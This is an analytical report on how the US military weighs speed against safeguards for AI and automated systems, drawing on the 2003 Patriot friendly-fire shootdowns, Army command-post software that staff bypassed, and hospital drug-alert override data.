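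The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 is a statute, so the board cannot waive it. Section 1061 requires the department to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, with an unclassified explanation and an expected duration. This makes such waivers easier to trace, but it covers only that directive. Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The first assessments of major systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year, are due by January 2028. By then the memorandum's 30-day target will have been in force for almost two years. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. The act therefore guarantees an assessment of the department's larger systems, but not any particular safeguard in them.

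The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, is more useful for judging designs. The E edition, published in 2012 and amended in 2023, lists five kinds of measure against a hazard, in order of preference. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical planning tool.

| Preference | Measure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard through design | The model cannot write coordinates, and the software copies them from a verified database |
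| 2 | Reduce the risk by altering the design | The model can suggest targets only from a list that analysts have already checked |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | The software blocks any target that appears on a no-strike list |
| 4 | Provide warning devices | A pop-up tells the user that a location conflicts with another report |
| 5 | Use signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | A standing order tells officers to check every draft |

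Warnings and procedures rank low because they work only if people respond to them. The standard advises against relying on the fifth category alone for hazards that could cause the most serious accidents. A cognitive forcing function is harder to rank because it blocks the user's progress, as an engineered feature might, but prevents a mistake only if the user actually thinks. A safety engineer could reasonably rank it close to a warning and ask whether the designers could remove the hazard instead. The staff at Fort Polk did something similar when they kept their tools from writing courses of action.

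The standard binds contractors only when their contracts cite it, and it too is non-statutory. It covers accidents, and a programme office might not count a wrong paragraph in a draft order as an accident.

Any of these measures would have to be tested to show whether it works, and the department has fewer people to oversee the tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to about 45, saying some of its functions were redundant or not required by statute. The office still exists because the law requires it, but the law did not prevent the staff cut.

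### The case for speed and its critics

The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command has said that AI cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to aircrew from 20–30 minutes to seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 to 150 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so a crew could have flown into the danger before the warning arrived. The general gave no error rate, but even an imperfect warning may be more useful than an accurate one that arrives too late.

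This example supports using AI much more strongly than it supports removing friction. Suppose the software delivers a warning in 10 seconds and an analyst then spends 30 seconds checking it. The crew waits 40 seconds instead of at least 20 minutes, so the headquarters keeps about 97% of the time it saved. The argument for removing the check is stronger if warnings arrive faster than analysts can check them, or if the whole task lasts only seconds. Michael told senators that the department hopes to intercept hypersonic missiles within 90 seconds of launch. A 30-second check would take a third of that time, and any human check would have to happen earlier, when people set the rules for the interceptor.

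Supporters of the memorandum can also point to waste. Courtney notes that an AI tool authorized for the Army's enterprise network needs a separate assessment for each setting in the field. Some of these assessments are sensible, since a tool may behave differently without a reliable connection. But when two offices test the same thing in the same conditions, the second test delays soldiers and may produce no new information. A board that removes such duplication could leave more time for checks that matter. And if a named official waives a rule, there is at least someone to hold responsible, which is better than staff quietly working around it.

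Critics focus mainly on who decides which checks matter. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a George Washington University law article, argues that the memorandum turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". Each exception requires judgement, and retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the acquisition staff who would exercise it. The article also argues that "any lawful use" contracts shift risk management from the vendor to the government while the government is losing people who could do it.

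An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, gives this argument some support. The office surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Four described requirements that did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. These findings suggest that the department was short of people to judge what it could safely waive, but they do not show that the January memorandum caused the gaps, because the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage.

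The two sides are partly arguing about different delays. The memorandum's supporters are most convincing about the months between a model's release and its arrival in a headquarters. Interface friction adds seconds or minutes after the tool has arrived, and whether that is too much depends on the task. The word "blocker" can cover both delays, and a policy that rewards speed in general gives officials little reason to distinguish between them.

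Better records of errors would help, and the House version of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would create a programme to identify and analyse AI incidents across the department. This could provide error data to set beside the monthly speed figures. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, after an attempt to open debate on the Senate's version had failed. As of October, Congress had not settled the final text.

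## Patriot air defence in 2003: a safeguard removed by one order

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot, a highly automated air defence system whose crews it had trained to act fast. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. After the first shootdown, commanders required an extra step before a battery could fire. No more than about ten days later, an officer gave an order that removed this step, and two missiles launched, although he may only have meant to prepare to fire.

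### How a Patriot crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van where two operators watch a screen. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The battery's computer follows each object that the radar detects as a "track" and marks it with a symbol for what it appears to be, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends this signal in code, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

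Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes the Patriot system's two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and a wrong classification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success against Iraqi Scuds then made the Army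 complacent about the mode's limits.

The time an operator has to decide depends on the target. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi ballistic missile and three to four for another, and a crew gets only part of that. For the Tornado, the British inquiry put the decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's handling of human factors in the system, puts it at under ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, which might come from measuring from different moments. A friction that added 30 seconds would use about half of the longer estimate and would last more than three times as long as the shorter one.

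### The Tornado

At 2348 Greenwich time on 22 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was already 23 March in Kuwait, so sources give both dates. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

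Several checks that could have identified the aircraft were missing or had failed:

- The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working. The Tornado's was not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

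Because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, they were also broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them.

The board's most important finding for the study of friction was that, if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In Su and colleagues' writing experiment, a delay alone did not reliably make people think. Here a delay might have saved two lives even if nobody had used it to think, because new information was about to arrive. But the crew couldn't know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

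Sources disagree about whether the crew had to approve the shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's mistake and authorised the launch. The presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which fits Scharre's version better but is not conclusive. Scharre's version would mean that the battery had a confirmation step, which failed because the operator trusted the computer too much, while the presentation's would mean that there was no such step.

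US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The effect of that change depended on the engagement mode:

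| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Bringing the launchers to ready was effectively permission to fire in automatic mode, whereas semi-automatic mode would have left one more decision to make. Standby blocked necessary launches as well as mistaken ones, so a crew had to lift it whenever a real missile approached. Fighter pilots have mostly kept their automatic ground-collision system on, but that system acts only when a crash is imminent, while standby held up every engagement. Any protection standby gave depended on somebody checking the track before giving the order to lift it.

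On 2 April two F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home White had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

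The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. White saw the missiles coming and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

The order disabled the safeguard, in the sense used earlier, because it switched the step off. The case is unusual because the officer may not have realised everything his order would do. He gave it at battalion level, but its effect depended on a setting in the batteries below him. A clearer design would have required separate commands to prepare the launchers and to permit firing.

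The false track probably came from interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for this missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead. Scharre describes that as a possibility and says Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

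If interference was the cause, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the track, because the radars were producing the error together. IFF probably would not have helped much either, since the track did not belong to an aircraft that could reply. The missing check was information that did not depend on those radars.

### Where the accounts differ

The evidence for the standby step is good but thinner than frequent retelling suggests. Hawley and Scharre both describe it, but Scharre corresponded with Hawley about the incident and later wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, so their accounts are not fully independent. The British summary covers only the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, does not mention standby in the public summary of its Patriot inquiry, and the full report is classified.

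The best support is Central Command's own summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. It says that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles launched, and that this broke the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The summary does not identify the procedures, but it shows that changing the launchers' status was a separate step with its own rules, as Hawley's account implies.

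The officer's intention is less certain. The Washington Post wrote that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. That is a paraphrase, and Central Command's phrase "to launch status" fits Hawley's version at least as well. But Central Command's summary also says that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they intended to fire. If so, they took the second look and reached the wrong answer, and a clearer interface might not have helped. It would have helped if they did not intend to fire, because in that case the second look never took place.

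The Army and Central Command also seem to have differed over blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considered the reprimand unjustified because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Trust and its rivals

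Hawley's main explanation is that the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare people to supervise it. In his 2007 report, he quotes a description of the culture as "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include this information. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, so he has an obvious stake in this explanation but did not invent it in hindsight.

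The British board supports him on the main point. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. But it listed training alongside seven other contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the faulty IFF and the planning of aircraft routes.

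The Defense Science Board's first criticism was of identification equipment. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised poor links between air defence systems, as well as a largely automatic operating method suited to heavy missile attacks. The war was very different from such attacks, with Patriot engaging nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

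On those figures, the crews' trust was misplaced even though the system worked well against missiles. The panel judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. But with more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, software that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced as many false alarms as correct ones. The crews could learn almost nothing about that error rate from the system's success against real missiles. Two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, although that is only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties.

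*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to how the Army and the contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Operators tested it only near the end, when the basic design was too hard to change. According to the article, more experienced crews would probably not have done much better, because they would still have had little time or information for overruling the computer. Hawley agrees about the development process, so the dispute is mostly about how much difference better training could have made.

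The explanations also fit the two shootdowns differently. A working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, according to the British board, but probably not the F/A-18 shootdown. Better communications might have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. The batteries and command centre involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in contact, and sharing reports made them more confident in the same mistake. Unexamined trust is relevant to both shootdowns but is the hardest of these causes to measure.

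### What changed and what lasted

After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, also barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

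This second-person approval was much more durable than standby, perhaps partly because no one in the battery or the battalion could remove it by changing a setting. It was also far more restrictive. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily for the coalition, no more missiles came, so the rule's survival does not show that it would have lasted through a sustained attack.

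The Army's internal changes were less complete. It added more oversight to the decisions before a launch, and instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question a classification. The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post meant to take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. In 2006 it tested the centre together with software written to fix the wartime problems, but simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reported the following year.

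Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems in both the system and the training. Hawley disagreed a year later. He accepted that the Army now recognised the system could be wrong, but he said that training was not substantially longer and crews still changed jobs before they became proficient. He also said that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's evidence is more detailed than Scharre's, and he had taken part in the testing.

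The British board's recommendations included closer co-ordination between the organisations that planned airspace use and those that ran operations. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, also recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew without taking time from the Patriot operators. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

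The same kind of mistake has since happened with another system. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* notes that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### A planning staff has more time

Most planning staffs do not face the time pressure of a Patriot crew. For a brigade with eight hours to plan, a 30-second step takes about a thousandth of the available time. The staff can also compare a language model's draft with the original order, call a subordinate unit or ask another officer. A draft usually passes through several hands before anyone acts on it, whereas an interceptor reaches its target within seconds or minutes. A planning staff therefore has a much weaker excuse for removing a check. An officer approving targets from a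 fast-moving queue faces time pressure closer to the Patriot operator's, particularly if a strike follows soon after approval.

Patriot operators also do a different kind of work from staff who use language models. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Staff who use language models face a steady flow of material, most of it plausible, and are more likely to stop checking because they approve so many items than because nothing has happened for hours.

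Confusion like that over launcher status could happen in a headquarters at any tempo. Suppose a planning tool sends approved orders to subordinate units automatically, and the staff puts a hold on outgoing messages after a mistake. An officer who lifts the hold to prepare the next order could release everything in the queue. Having eight hours to plan would not prevent this if the screen did not show that lifting the hold would send the queued messages.

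False agreement could also mislead a staff with plenty of time. If two AI tools summarise the same mistaken spot report, their matching summaries may look like confirmation, much as the second battery's report did. An "Are you sure?" prompt would probably do little, because the officer would already be confident. A prompt for a source that neither tool had used would take longer to answer, but it might expose the error.

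## Army command-post software and the tools soldiers used instead

A Patriot crew had no other system to use, but most command-post staff can open a spreadsheet, send a chat message or pick up a pencil when the official software is slow. The US Army's experience with two older systems shows when staff turned to such tools. This evidence is mostly about unintended delays, because neither system was designed to slow people down to make them think.

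The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) was for intelligence analysts. It combined 16 older applications and sorted reports from more than 700 sources into one database of people, vehicles, units, events and other items that analysts could search and map. Command Post of the Future (CPOF) was for commanders and the wider staff, and let people in different headquarters share maps and plans. It began as a DARPA project and became an official Army programme in 2006.

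### Failures, training and a dropped requirement

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, followed DCGS-A for more than a decade. According to DOT&E (2012), the system averaged 3.8 hours between essential failures in a 2011 laboratory test, against a requirement of 160. Software caused 15 of the 16 essential failures. In a field test the next year, reboots and breakdowns interrupted users during important tasks about every 8 hours, and users often had to redo lost work. DOT&E judged the system ineffective, unsuitable and vulnerable to cyberattack.

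The Pentagon approved full deployment of a cut-down version that December. After the failed field test, an Army council removed the 160-hour requirement, which was presumably the kind of non-statutory rule that the 2026 waiver board can lift. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) reports that a later version, tested in May 2015, ran for 28 hours between system failures at brigade level, which was better than before but less than a fifth of the old requirement. DOT&E still found this version effective, and it was available 99% of the time.

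DCGS-A also took a long time to learn. The Washington Times (2013) quotes the Government Accountability Office as saying that the system required 80 hours of basic training and could be difficult to operate. The brigade in the 2015 test got far more training than that, roughly what an average unit would get in 18 to 24 months. Its intelligence officers compared the training needed to that of a tank crew. Even so, users rated the system between 49 and 50 on a standard 100-point usability scale, where commercial firms look for at least 70, and the score did not rise as they gained experience during the test.

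### Two weeks at Fort Bliss

The 2015 test is the most useful evidence because testers watched a brigade and its battalions use DCGS-A in a simulated war. They hid clues to ten enemy activities, such as bomb-making and troop movements, among terabytes of other intelligence. The staff found the clues to all ten. The brigade commander said the system produced in hours what would otherwise have taken days or weeks, but people still avoided parts of it.

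The clearest example is a tool for requesting drones and other sensors. The Army ordered the brigade to use it, but the staff went back to an Excel spreadsheet and a chat program. Operators said a request took over an hour with the official tool and minutes with the old method. Some also couldn't see what advantage the tool was meant to offer. The chat program was itself part of DCGS-A, so the staff would have appeared active in a log of system use even while bypassing the tool.

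Time pressure seems to have mattered too. Brigade staff were enthusiastic about DCGS-A, but battalion staff, who were closer to the fighting, said it was very hard to update the system while tracking a battle. Some battalion analysts tracked the battle with pencil and paper and filled in the database afterwards. The database would then have been fairly complete, but it would not have shown what the analysts were using when they made their decisions.

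The two groups' usability scores did not differ significantly, despite what they said in interviews. DOT&E suggests that some of the battalions' dissatisfaction came from workload instead of the software. If so, a survey about an AI tool's checking step could miss the people most likely to skip that step.

Battalion analysts also complained that brigade analysts changed some entries in the data they sent up and returned the database without marking the changes. The battalion then had to search the whole database to find them. Its analysts were willing to check the changes, but asked that the brigade tell them what it had altered or that the software highlight it. A language-model tool that marked which parts of an order it had rewritten would save its users the same search.

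### The requests for Palantir

Other units wanted commercial software from Palantir, which now builds the Maven Smart System, for the same kind of analysis. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) cites a June 2013 GAO report that said Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps had chosen to field Palantir's software after finding it "easy to use" and "effective" in Afghanistan. Route Fifty's *Resistance to DCGS-A persists* (2015) reports that special operations units that asked for Palantir said the existing systems did not meet their needs. Members of Congress objected to Pentagon pressure to deny such requests.

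The Army told Inside Defense that it was not blocking Palantir but was concerned about how the product would work with DCGS-A. The concern was reasonable, because an analyst's findings are less useful if the neighbouring headquarters can't open them. In December 2014 the Army also announced teams of experts to help with training, treating the complaints about ease of use as a problem that better instruction could fix.

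In June 2016, GAO rejected Palantir's protest against the terms of the next contract (Nextgov, *Army eyes DCGS reforms on Capitol Hill*, 2016), but a federal court sided with the company later that year. The Army eventually chose Palantir for a later stage of the programme. However, DOT&E (2022) found that tests after the contract award had not satisfactorily shown that the new software could take in intelligence data, convert it to a common format and correlate it. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023) reports that the Army made the software available to users anyway, before formally fielding it and without an adequate operational test.

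The requests are therefore good evidence that soldiers found Palantir's product easier, but weak evidence that it gave them better intelligence. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013) had called for a comparative test of DCGS-A and commercial products, but the Army and the testers had not yet agreed on what it should contain. A staff choosing between two language models would have the same problem, because it would notice within a day which was quicker but might take months to learn which made more mistakes.

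### Command Post of the Future

The public test record for CPOF is much thinner, partly because the Army introduced it under an urgent wartime release. In a 2013 announcement carried by MilitarySpot, the Army said CPOF would "finally" have a formal operational test after about a decade in the field.

One weakness of CPOF was that soldiers forgot how to use parts of it. *The Retention of Digital Skills* (Bink, Wampler and Cage, 2011) tested 36 soldiers just after training and again five weeks later. Performance fell on 9 of 18 skills, although overall retention was fairly high. Soldiers retained the skills for sharing work less well than other skills, even though sharing was a main purpose of the system. They also had few chances to practise, because units generally set up CPOF only for deployments and staff exercises.

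For *Fixing the Information Faucet* (2020), Major John Bolton, an Army aviator, informally surveyed 60 soldiers and civilian employees and concluded that units rarely used the Army's digital command systems when they had a choice. When the pandemic forced headquarters to work remotely in spring 2020, many tactical units left CPOF unused and turned to WhatsApp, Zoom, Line and ordinary conference calls. The survey was small, and Bolton was arguing for simpler systems. The pandemic also tested how well systems supported office work from home, which CPOF's satellite terminals and servers were not built for.

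Bolton also writes that his brigade practised for months with paper maps and radios, then had to use CPOF at a training centre because it was the only authorised tool. The brigade complied, although this took considerable time and people, and its commander spoke through an awkward click-to-talk function with a telephone within reach. An order can evidently keep a disliked tool in use while evaluators are watching. But the staff at Fort Bliss went back to Excel despite the Army's instructions, even though testers were watching. The difference may be that Bolton's brigade had no permitted alternative.

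The paper methods may have been at least as good as the software. Bolton argues that icons on a screen give a headquarters false confidence, because they show where its own vehicles are and almost nothing about the enemy. He cites a training-centre commander who said that units understood the situation better during their first 72 hours of working on paper than after they had set up their digital systems. If that is right, some of the staffs that abandoned the official software also avoided this false confidence.

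Soldiers thought the concept of CPOF's successor, the Command Post Computing Environment, was an improvement, but C4ISRNET's *Here are the Pentagon's issues with the Army's new command post* (2020) reports that testers found problems with collaboration and managing operations. The Army replied that it had revised the software four times by the time the test report was written. DOT&E (2024) reports that a December 2021 assessment found the software effective but not suitable, because it was unreliable.

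### Did staffs abandon slow tools or broken ones?

A defender of friction-adding designs could object that these units abandoned tools that failed them, and that they would keep using a tool that works but takes a little longer. Some cases support this objection better than others.

| Tool | Problem | What the staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-intelligence module, 2015 | Two incidents lost about 130 hours of work | Got permission to use other tools |
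| CPOF's successor | At times staffs could not use it | Went back to methods such as paper maps |
| Sensor-request tool, 2015 | Over an hour instead of minutes, with no benefit some users could see | Used Excel and chat |
| DCGS-A database in battle, 2015 | Too hard to update while tracking the fight | Used pencil and paper, then updated it |
| Transfers between databases, 2015 | About 2 hours instead of under 20 minutes | Kept using the slow method |

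The tools in the top two rows plainly failed. The sensor-request tool is the best counterexample, since operators said it took too long, not that it crashed, although its collection manager also thought it was overcomplicated. The battle-tracking case is similar, because a database that was useful to the brigade became a burden to a battalion in contact with the enemy. This suggests that whether a tool "works" depends partly on how much time its users have.

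The database transfers suggest that staffs don't always choose the fastest method. DOT&E (2015) explains that the unit chose this method from four because it seemed the most flexible, and the staff wanted to send data when things were quiet rather than at a fixed hour. But the method opened a new connection for every entry, so a database with 951 entries needed 951 connections. A later laboratory test showed how much time this wasted. The unit could have had both speed and flexibility by scheduling a transfer a minute or two ahead, but it probably didn't know that. This case is therefore weak evidence that people accept a delay if they can choose when it happens, though that may be true.

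The objection is half right. Staffs tolerated DCGS-A's overall slowness because the system found things they could not find by hand, but they abandoned a particular step when a quicker route gave them what looked like the same product. A checking step added to a language model is therefore less likely to survive, because the output looks the same with or without it. Users who sit through a prompt usually can't see the error it prevented, just as operators of the sensor-request tool could not see what they gained from the extra hour they spent.

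### Accidental slowness and deliberate friction

One reason not to apply these cases directly to a 30-second check is that their delays were much longer. The sensor-request tool took an hour, and half a minute is less than 1% of that. At Fort Bliss, intelligence on targets took a median of about 30 minutes to get from arrival in DCGS-A to transmission to the artillery's system. The staff might not have noticed another 30 seconds.

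But small delays add up for busy people. During the test, the brigade's main command post lost 9 hours and 3 minutes of work to nine server failures over 224 hours of operation. A 30-second step on five items an hour would have taken about as long. The failures also affected the busiest people most. The fire support analyst, who handled requests for artillery, had one about every 16 hours. Friction added to each item follows the same pattern, because the person with the longest queue encounters it most often.

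Accidental slowness and deliberate friction also need different fixes. Engineers can speed up a database transfer without losing anything, but if they remove a pause meant to make an officer reconsider, they also remove a safeguard. Testers can't distinguish these two kinds of delay with a stopwatch or a usability survey, so they would have to know in advance which delays were intentional and measure what those delays achieved.

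DCGS-A had one deliberate barrier, but it was meant to protect secrets, not to prompt reflection. In the 2012 field test, the software that combined reports into a single picture was in a top-secret area, while most of the reports were only classified Secret. Razor wire and guarded entrances separated the area from the rest of the headquarters, and data had to pass through an electronic guard. DOT&E judged that this separation slowed the exchange of information enough to make the system ineffective. The problem did not appear in the earlier laboratory test because a single secured door connected the two sides there.

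The Army kept its secrecy rules but removed the top-secret part of the system, deployed the rest and left users to combine reports partly by hand. When it restored that part in the next version, it put the combining tools on both sides of the barrier so that people had less need to cross. The barrier survived because the Army changed the work around it. A pop-up that asks an officer to reconsider a draft lacks the criminal law and long habit that support secrecy. Its designers could still learn from the razor wire, because a step that takes seconds in a laboratory may take much longer in a tent.

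### New software and old habits

The Army now intends to replace much of its command software with Next Generation Command and Control, which GAO describes as aiming to be a mobile system of hardware, software and infrastructure for reliable and secure communications. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memorandum that an early prototype, built by a team of companies led by Anduril, was "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. After the memorandum leaked, the Army said that it had dealt with the weaknesses, and that finding them early showed its security process was working. Anduril called the memorandum an outdated snapshot.

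The memorandum was about intruders and leaks, but the missing record of users' actions also means a commander cannot know whether officers read a warning for a minute or dismiss it in a second. If the Army's fixes include reliable logs, the new system could provide better evidence of how users respond to friction than either of its predecessors did.

Logs inside the official system would not cover private phones. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that Hegseth had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send details of air strikes in Yemen a few hours before they happened. Hegseth said that he had shared nothing classified and that the report exonerated him. The inspector general treated his messages as one instance of a department-wide problem with unapproved apps, and a companion report linked the problem partly to the lack of an approved app that did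 the same job. These findings cover the whole department, so they don't show how often command posts use such apps. They do suggest that the behavior in Bolton's examples from 2020 was not limited to the pandemic, and that senior officials do it too.

Staffs now also have approved language models. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website for its military and civilian personnel, with a version of Google's Gemini, and it later added models from other companies. The Army already had its own tools, including CamoGPT and the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. At the launch, the department emphasised free training and a feature that bases answers on Google searches to reduce fabrication. Both may help, but an officer can still copy an answer into an order without pausing.

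The department has announced that GenAI.mil passed a million users within a few months. It does not appear to have published which warnings or verification steps the site's tools show, who is allowed to change them, or how often users follow them. The user total does not measure how often people check the answers. The site also offers several models, so if one model requires a justification, a hurried officer can switch to another approved model that does not. A checking step would therefore probably have to apply to the whole site.

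The Army could get better data by repeating the Fort Bliss method, with errors planted in AI drafts instead of hidden clues to enemy activity. Some staffs would have the checking step and others would not, and testers would count the errors that reached the final order. Testers would also need to watch for staffs using spreadsheets, private phones and pencils instead of the software. Collecting enough data would be hard. In 2015 the Army's testers produced 6,090 files but had enough data to assess only 61 of their 113 measures quantitatively.

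## Hospital alerts that were overridden and a hard stop that was withdrawn

Hospital alert logs provide the kind of data that the testers at Fort Bliss struggled to gather. When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. Like staff in a command post, doctors are often in a hurry, and their mistakes can kill. Researchers can read the patient's notes afterwards and judge whether the doctor was right, which would be much harder with a military decision.

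Drug alerts warn doctors about a decision they have already made, usually for a patient they know. Doctors who override an alert are trusting their own judgement over the machine's, so hospital records are weak evidence about over-trust, such as an officer approving a language model's draft unread. The records are much better evidence about how people treat a warning after they have seen it hundreds of times.

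### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Override rates are high almost everywhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) report 850,672 medication alerts at a Canadian hospital in 2023, or about 97 an hour. Staff overrode 98% of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found more than three alerts for every medicine that doctors ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors there overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% the log contained no reason.

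Schneider and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were sensible. Other researchers have, and in the 2020 review the share of overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share was never below 63.4% for allergy alerts, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs.

Overrides can also be mostly appropriate overall but dangerous in one category. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study at a 793-bed teaching hospital where doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% were for alerts that suggested a different medicine because of a patient's kidneys. In another study covered by Becker's Hospital Review, 81.6% of 2,448 overrides in intensive care, where time is often short, were judged appropriate. Inappropriate overrides were followed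 by more actual and potential harm from drugs than appropriate ones.

According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a user may appropriately override an alert because it is a duplicate, the case is a known exception, or the clinical decision is justified.

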